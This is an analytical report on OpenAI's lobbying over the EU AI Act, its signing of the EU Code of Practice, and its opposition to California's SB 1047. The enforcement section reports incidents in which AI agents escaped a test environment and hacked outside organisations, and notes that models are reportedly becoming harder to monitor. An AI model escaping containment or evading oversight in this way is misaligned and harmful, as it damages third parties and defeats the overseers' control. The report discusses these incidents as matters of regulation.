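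OpenAI replied to TIME that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had changed a great deal since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The Commission's account comes from its meeting records and one unnamed official. The official recalled that OpenAI's staff, like other large technology companies, feared overregulation, and said that at the June 2022 meeting, three months before the White Paper, they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

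### Which requests resemble the law

Parliament voted on its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, and that version resembled three of the four requests. It did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, and it left out the amendment on human-like text. It also included an exemption that, in Leufer's view, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on systems that merely help a person decide. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

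Parliament had also added duties for developers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A new article, 28b, would require developers to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of text and image generators would also have to disclose that content came from AI and summarise their use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making foundation models a separate category. Parliament's version was a negotiating position, though Perrigo called it the final text, and it changed again before it became law.

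The adopted Act matches OpenAI's wishes less closely. Its employment category now mentions "targeted" job advertisements, and it exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. It does not restore the amendment on human-like text. But it has no general exemption for safety updates, only one for changes the provider planned for in the first assessment. It also gives the makers of general-purpose models legal duties of their own, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not.

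The order of events also weakens the claim that the White Paper changed the law. In December 2022, three months after OpenAI sent it, the Council adopted a position that applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, left the details to the Commission, and kept the misuse clause that OpenAI wanted to delete. Three months later, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further against OpenAI's position by proposing that systems such as ChatGPT, which write complex text without human oversight, should count as high-risk.

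Parliament changed course between March and June, when OpenAI was already lobbying there. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence, members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI in March 2023. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had four each, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, said OpenAI presented ChatGPT's abilities to her, assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and called for "flexibility". Over the year up to mid-October, OpenAI had seven of the 277 registered meetings, or under 3%.

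Many others wanted the same result. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023, as OpenAI had, to regulate the risk of applications instead of the technology. A group of trade associations had published BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* in response to the French proposal. The US government warned in October 2022 that risk-management duties for every provider of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Some members of Parliament had similar concerns without being lobbied, including Axel Voss, a German conservative, who thought the March proposal would label many harmless activities as high-risk.

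OpenAI probably had some influence as one member of a large, well-connected coalition. Nobody has published a document in which a lawmaker credits a change to OpenAI, and it is quite possible that Parliament would have written much the same text without the company's lobbying.

### What Altman said in public

On 16 May 2023, between the March meetings and the June vote, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to enforce safety standards by withdrawing licences. He then began a tour that he expected to cover 17 cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023). In talks and in meetings with heads of government, he repeatedly called for global regulation of AI.

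In London on 24 May, Altman told Reuters that the draft European law "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back", as quoted by DW. He told other reporters that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not, since there were technical limits to what was possible. Gizmodo reported that he was concerned the law might classify both ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as high-risk. According to Malay Mail (2023), Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, responded by pointing to his plan for a voluntary pact to help companies prepare for the law. The Decoder (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of Parliament, said Altman was pushing his agenda in individual countries and would not change the law's direction.

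Altman withdrew the threat within two days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* quotes his tweet, in which he described a very productive week of conversations and said OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

Perrigo contrasted these public calls for regulation with OpenAI's private lobbying. The contrast is partly fair, because OpenAI had not published its proposed amendments and had sought them months before Altman began his tour. But newspapers reported in late May that Altman disliked the European draft, so he was hardly hiding his opposition.

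Altman's reasons are harder to reconcile. A licence applies to a model and its maker before any customer uses the model, but OpenAI had argued in Brussels that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself" and became risky only in certain uses. Altman wanted licences only for the most powerful systems, which might exclude GPT-3, by then almost three years old, but he also objected when European lawmakers considered strict rules for GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model. He could consistently prefer one kind of strict rule to another. Still, he told senators that the government should have power over such models before their release, and a week later he raised the possibility of leaving the EU, where lawmakers were about to claim some of that power.

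OpenAI's public and private positions only partly matched. It was consistent about its dislike of the high-risk label, but much less consistent about whether governments should regulate models or uses.

### The final negotiations

After Parliament's vote, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met behind closed doors to agree on one text, in talks known as trilogues. Other companies' lobbying at this stage is well documented because the Swedish government released papers the companies had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when companies deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, who would have checked the models. Meta sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

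There is much less documentation of OpenAI's part. The company met the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, on 31 May 2023, shortly before the trilogues began. The Commission later released the minutes in response to Henning's request, *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* (2023). Henning's second request, *Documents related to several meetings 05.09*, concerned a meeting with Breton's cabinet on 26 September, in the middle of the negotiations. The meetings show that OpenAI had access to senior officials, but they are weak evidence of what it wanted by then. Its detailed requests date from a year earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

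In November the talks nearly failed because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed intense lobbying by large technology companies, including visits to Europe by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The group counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry and trade associations.

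Its own evidence also suggests a different cause. France hoped that Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, would build a European rival to ChatGPT. One of Mistral's advisers, the former digital minister Cédric O, was campaigning against the foundation-model rules. Three campaign groups later concluded, in research summarised by Corpwatchers, that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had worked alongside the American firms to weaken the Act. Wanting to protect Mistral gave the French government its own reason to resist the rules, regardless of what Altman said on his tour.

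The three governments did not get everything they wanted. In December 2023, negotiators reached a preliminary deal that limited how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate, according to *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023). The deal became the two levels of duties in the Act, which Parliament approved in March 2024. According to Il Globo, OpenAI then called the Act an important framework and said it would comply because the law required it and because the law's aims matched its own mission. The company later signed the voluntary Code of Practice that details the duties on general-purpose models.

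### Sound regulation, or a burden for customers?

There was a serious argument for OpenAI's position. The harm in the hiring example depends on things that the software firm and the supermarket decide, such as which applications the tool reads, how it scores them and whether a person reviews the rejections. OpenAI could not learn any of that by testing GPT-3. If lawmakers had classed the whole model as high-risk, they would have imposed the same duties on customers who mostly wanted summaries and translations. Some who agreed with OpenAI had no model to sell. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open copyright licences, argued that the Act already covered the firms that build high-risk systems, and that model makers who wanted those firms' business had every incentive to help them comply.

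The counterargument is that a law regulating only uses makes the software firm certify a tool it cannot fully check. If GPT-3 is biased against certain names because of its training text, the firm cannot inspect that text or retrain the model. The firm is also usually much smaller than the company that supplies the model. The market had not solved this problem. Stanford University researchers found in 2023 that providers of foundation models "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data and computing power, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A small customer probably could not have obtained information that the public could not.

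OpenAI told the EU that, because customers reached GPT-3 through its servers, it could review who signed up, give extra scrutiny to proposed uses in fields such as law and medicine, and stop repeated abuse. This also undercuts part of the case for leaving model makers out, the US government's argument that suppliers may have little idea how customers use their systems. A company with that much oversight could reasonably carry some legal responsibility for what it saw.

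The critics have the better argument on this point, though classing every general-purpose model as high-risk would have been a poor remedy. In the White Paper, OpenAI offered regulators more self-assessment, but none of the wording it proposed would have required it to give customers the information they needed to meet their own duties. The Act as adopted does require this, and the software firm in the example still has to certify its tool.

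## What did OpenAI accept by signing the EU Code of Practice in 2025?

The AI Act sets out only briefly what makers of general-purpose models must do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the detail. The next day, OpenAI promised to sign it. The Act already required most of what OpenAI accepted. The Code added precise instructions for complying, more reporting to regulators, and a copyright chapter that one rival declined to sign.

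### A voluntary route to binding duties

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for every general-purpose model, and Article 55 covers the safety of the most powerful ones. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing gives no immunity, as the law firm Jones Day pointed out in *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and a breach of the Act can still lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

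The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces them, could not impose fines until a year later. The wait is two years for models that were already on the market when the duties began. This longer grace period does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

### What the three chapters added

The transparency chapter is the least demanding. OpenAI must complete a standard form documenting each general-purpose model and make the information available to the AI Office and to firms that build on the model. OpenAI had previously chosen which models got a system card, and had left out GPT-4.1. The Act's documentation duties, by contrast, cover every general-purpose model a company sells in the EU. OpenAI does not have to publish the form, so the public gains less than regulators and customers.

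The copyright chapter has five measures. One requires OpenAI to identify and comply with "rights reservations" when crawling the web (EPRS 2025). These are the signals a website uses to refuse copying for purposes such as AI training. OpenAI had let site owners block its crawler since 2023, but the Code also requires it to respect technical barriers such as paywalls, try to stop its models from producing infringing copies, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. OpenAI has said very little about this chapter. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's compliance and calls the Code a framework for "transparency, safety, and security", but leaves out copyright.

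The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which include OpenAI's most capable ones. One measure, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), requires companies to decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already worked in roughly this way. The larger change is that OpenAI must now show its reasoning to a regulator. It has to give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model, notify it of serious incidents, and normally bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival, but that gives it no defence under Article 55.

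OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, ten months after the duties began. The document summarizes OpenAI's framework for the Code and also serves as its framework under California law. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Critics cited by Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, noted that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework the year before. The Code put manipulation back among the risks OpenAI covers, but the company calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", sets no risk tiers for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It defines tiers for the other three risks, although most of those for loss of control are also exploratory.

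The new framework has two gaps. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among systemic risks. OpenAI's four categories do not include them. The framework also mainly covers released models, and it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Two months after the framework's publication, an OpenAI system attacked another company during an internal test.

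### The drafting and the complaints about access

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The stakeholders included model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The text was due in May 2025 and arrived in July.

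Before the Code was finished, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the result (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The groups relied on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the companies said to have had privileged access. The two groups also planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The European Writers' Council, which took part, called the procedure flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

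Others praised the process as inclusive, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), which also reported complaints that the speed and the technical knowledge required kept people out. Those barriers favour companies with large policy teams, even when everyone is invited. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, argued that the drafting ignored what lawmakers had agreed in the Act, and the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

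The Code isn't necessarily balanced just because both sides complained about it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited all model providers to sign the final text, which she described as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Those stakeholders included the Code's critics as well as the companies, so her remark doesn't show who had more influence. There is little evidence about OpenAI in particular. Access makes influence possible but doesn't show what a company asked for, and the drafters needed to hear from the people who build these models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* attributes the pressure over signing to other companies. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without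 significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

### OpenAI's announcement of July 2025

On 11 July, the day after the code was published, a spokesman said OpenAI was still examining it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The same day, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign, provided that the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved "the current version". This condition would have let OpenAI reconsider if governments had toughened the text at the last moment.

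Much of OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is about other things. OpenAI complained that in Europe "the limelight has been taken by regulation" and wanted to "flip the script". It made these requests of the EU:

- Make compliance with the Code and the Act as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses.
- Assess how regulation affects the pace of AI adoption and the supply of AI's "raw materials", including energy and training data.
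- Give investors in AI infrastructure long-term certainty.

The request about start-ups is reasonable and does not directly lighten OpenAI's duties, though many of those start-ups are its customers. The request about training data is closer to OpenAI's interests, because copyright is one of the main legal limits on what a developer may train on. OpenAI asked the EU to reconsider the supply of training data in the same post in which it promised to sign a copyright chapter.

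OpenAI also used the post to promote its business, launching a European programme of data centres, school versions of ChatGPT, work for governments and funds for start-ups. It said it had already submitted expressions of interest in the EU's planned "AI Gigafactories". A company that wants governments as customers has commercial reasons, largely separate from safety, to be on good terms with them.

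### Who signed, and the claim to be first

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced about 26 first signatories, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and objected to departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and demands that might expose trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) reported from Reuters. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal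 uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI claimed to have been "the first US company to sign" the Code. The claim is accurate if it means the first leading American developer to commit publicly. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described OpenAI as the second leading AI company to agree, after Mistral, which is French, and Google did not announce its decision until 30 July. But on 11 July 2025 OpenAI announced only that it intended to sign. The Commission released the first signatures together three weeks later, so the order in which companies submitted their forms is not public. A smaller American firm could have signed earlier without attracting notice.

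Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Jones Day expected companies outside the Code to face more complex compliance work and perhaps closer attention from the AI Office. Signatories also got a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. OpenAI later proposed that California accept its signature as compliance with state law. For a company that meant to keep selling in Europe, signing was probably less burdensome than staying out.

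Signing the Code is still modest evidence of cooperation, though much weaker than support for a rule that OpenAI could have escaped. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of the Code, so large developers had other options and some thought them worth taking. OpenAI could have skipped the copyright chapter, as xAI did, and made its own case for compliance under Article 53. By accepting the whole Code, it gave regulators a detailed standard to hold it to, and its early announcement may have made it harder for others to refuse.

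### Enforcement since August 2026

In May 2026, before regulators could demand it, OpenAI volunteered to give the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* treated the episode as a sign of weakness in Brussels, which depended on companies for access. OpenAI was more forthcoming than its closest rival, but the EU still had no dependable way to see a model that a company wanted to withhold.

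The Commission gained its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. In July, before these powers took effect, agents running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches of three organisations. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

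The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably the better date because his firm represents model providers in the EU. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale.

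The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. This is the most direct official judgement of OpenAI's cooperation under the Code so far, and it is unfavourable, though it comes through a news report and applies equally to Anthropic. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

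The Commission may not have the legal power to enforce the Act during testing. Constantin reported that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing, and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, has warned with three other lawmakers that the rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

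OpenAI's signature only partly fills this gap. The Code's safety measures cover decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it, so OpenAI has promised more care in development than the lawyers think the Act requires. But *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the Code was not intended to create new obligations. If the Act does not cover testing, the AI Office will struggle to fine anyone for breaking that promise.

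By late November 2026 the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions, and it had announced no finding on whether OpenAI complies. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking them to go further, with tests, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei thinks is nowhere near enough.

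### The Omnibus and the delayed high-risk rules

The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool built on GPT-3. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties that the Code covers kept their original dates. The delay therefore helps OpenAI's business customers more than OpenAI, though a model maker also gains when its customers can build products with lower legal costs.

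European industry's general message, according to Chatham House, was that the Act and the Code went too far, and in July 2025 the chief executives of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. OpenAI said in its July 2025 announcement that it had "advocated for greater simplification and harmonization" on behalf of start-ups and smaller firms, and a year later it called for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. It did not ask for a postponement in either statement. The statements show that OpenAI favoured the general direction of the Omnibus, but they are not evidence that it lobbied for the delay.

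## Why did OpenAI oppose California's SB 1047?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district is home to the leading AI companies, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. It did not claim that any of the bill's safety duties was impractical. Eleven months after opposing the bill, it agreed to sign the EU Code, which contains several of the same duties.

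### What the bill required

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The threshold for operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

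The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity. Developers were not responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, but did not have to guarantee that it would never happen.

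Suppose Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill, and in February 2026 OpenAI began training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million.

1. Before training, OpenAI would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and make sure it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. It would also have needed a written safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. OpenAI could redact trade secrets from the published version, but the attorney general could ask to see all of it.
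2. Before release, OpenAI would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rule applied to any use inside the company beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.
3. Within 30 days of release, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance for the attorney general, including an assessment of whether the protocol might fail.
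4. Each year an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked OpenAI's compliance, and OpenAI would have published the report with redactions.
5. If a safety incident occurred, OpenAI would have had 72 hours from learning of it to tell the attorney general. Incidents included stolen model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

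SB 1047 would have barred OpenAI from preventing its staff from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it. The protection would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It would have applied even if the company had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

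The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $15 million for this model. For later violations, the penalty could reach 30% of that cost, or $45 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. In judging whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, the court could compare its protocol with those of companies that built similarly powerful models.

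The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This fairly describes the bill's safety protocol, but the bill also required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases.

### What changed in August

Wiener weakened the bill about a week before OpenAI came out against it. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), developers who intentionally gave the state false information about their safety plans could previously have faced criminal penalties for perjury. Wiener removed those penalties and added a protection for smaller open-source developers. In the final text, a company that further trained someone else's large model legally counted as its developer only if it spent more than $10 million on that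 training.

He also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and for members from industry and the open-source community. The board would approve the agency's rules on audits and on which models the law covered.

Another change came from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. The final text was stricter than that. It allowed penalties for a violation that created an imminent threat, and it let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation without showing that anyone had been harmed.

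### The letter of 21 August

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener the company's objections in a letter copied to Newsom (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion and supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on developing and deploying frontier models safely. He then made four arguments against the bill.

Kwon mainly objected that regulating weapons risks is a federal task. He cited the bill's safety protocols, the Board of Frontier Models and enforcement by the attorney general, and argued that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies were better equipped to manage such risks. He also argued that states competing with these agencies for scarce experts would weaken both.

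He also argued that a single federal policy would help the United States compete with China and set global standards, while a "patchwork of state laws" would not. Decisions about open-source models were tied to export controls and investment rules, which states do not set. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he described as mainly federal responsibilities.

The other two arguments were about California's economy. Kwon wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation", but he neither identified a duty that would cause delay nor estimated its cost. He also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

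OpenAI proposed no amendments in the letter. It proposed federal policy instead of the bill and suggested that states focus on matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants. Kwon referred to the board's place within the existing agency, so he was responding to the amended bill, but he did not mention Wiener's recent concessions. Anthropic, by contrast, had proposed changes, some of which were adopted.

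### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day in a press release, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", and that the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would.

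His first point is right about the safety duties, since Kwon did not object to the shutdown capability, the audits, the 72-hour deadline or the whistleblower rules. But Kwon did object to provisions that had state bodies enforce the bill, so it is an exaggeration to say he didn't criticize "a single provision". Wiener went further when he claimed, according to Silicon Republic, that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions to be "reasonable and implementable". Kwon did not say this in his letter, though he did support the intent behind some provisions.

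Wiener's second point can be checked against what OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024.

| Duty under SB 1047 | What OpenAI had already promised |
|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety protocol | A published safety framework, promised at Seoul; the Preparedness Framework already existed |
| Test for catastrophic risks before release | Testing by its own staff and outsiders, promised to the White House |
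| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The same in substance, but with thresholds that OpenAI set for itself |
| Secure the model | Protection for the weights of unreleased models |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Sharing information about risks with governments, with no deadline |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No specific promise |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No promise of a yearly audit |
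| Protect whistleblowers | No promise |
| Pay penalties for violations | None |

Wiener was right about testing, the only commitment he named. The bill would also have required several things that OpenAI had never promised, and the attorney general could have enforced all of it. Kwon cited the voluntary commitments as a reason to leave the matter to Washington. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which he said included the commitments. They came before the order, as Kwon had noted earlier in the same letter. The error is minor, but it makes commitments that carried no penalties look more like regulation than they were.

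### Was federal regulation a realistic alternative?

Kwon's point about expertise has some merit. Federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons, and a state board with one weapons expert could struggle to judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build one. But Wiener's bill took federal agencies into account. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, state rules would have had to be consistent with that guidance, and the safety duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Developers and their auditors would also have done most of the work that required scarce experts.

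The bill would also have yielded to any federal law that preempted it, so OpenAI could have supported it as a temporary measure while continuing to ask Congress for a national law. One reasonable objection is that SB 1047 would have reached any developer doing business in California, so one state's legislature would in effect have made rules for the whole American industry, and companies would then have depended on Congress to undo them. That is a real drawback, though the federal law OpenAI said it wanted would have ended it.

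Congress was not close to passing a law regulating frontier AI models. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI cited three bills it had endorsed as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models." As Kwon described them, the first gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the second widened access to research resources, and the third supported AI education. None of these purposes involves requiring developers to test models or hold back dangerous ones. In May 2023, Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency, a much stronger measure, but OpenAI did not mention it in the letter.

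Wiener compared the situation with data privacy, where California had passed its own law because Congress had not acted. His doubts proved correct. In September 2026, no federal law yet required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). OpenAI could not have known this in August 2024, but it had little reason to expect a federal safety law soon, and its position in practice meant that developers' own promises would remain the main safeguard.

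### Would companies have left California?

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the rules would apply to companies that served Californians, wherever they had their headquarters. The bill's text supports him, since it defined a developer by the training of a large model and did not mention where the developer was based. OpenAI would have owed the same duties if it had moved its offices to Texas. Companies could have avoided the bill by keeping their models out of California, the other possibility Lofgren raised, but they would have had to give up the country's most populous state.

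One piece of evidence suggests that OpenAI took its own warning seriously. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over California regulation. The source was an anonymous person familiar with its property plans, and paused talks are easy to resume. Altman had already made and withdrawn a similar warning about Europe.

Newsom has since cited the number of AI companies in California as evidence that regulation does not drive them away. He said in 2024 that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, and gave the same figure in September 2026, after California had passed a milder law on frontier AI. This is weak evidence, because nobody has seen how companies would react to SB 1047 itself, and the two identical figures may come from the same outdated list.

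### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems develop.

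Newsom was right that the law's size threshold left a gap. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train. That is a reason to cover more models, though, and his veto left the large ones without these duties too. His complaint about basic functions is weaker. Developers would have had to guard against mass casualties and comparable harms whatever a model's everyday uses, and a model that mostly summarises documents may still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

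Newsom shared OpenAI's worry about innovation but rejected its main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in the national security implications of AI, and said a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His preference for judging AI by its use was closer to what OpenAI had told the EU in 2022 than to what Kwon wrote to Wiener.

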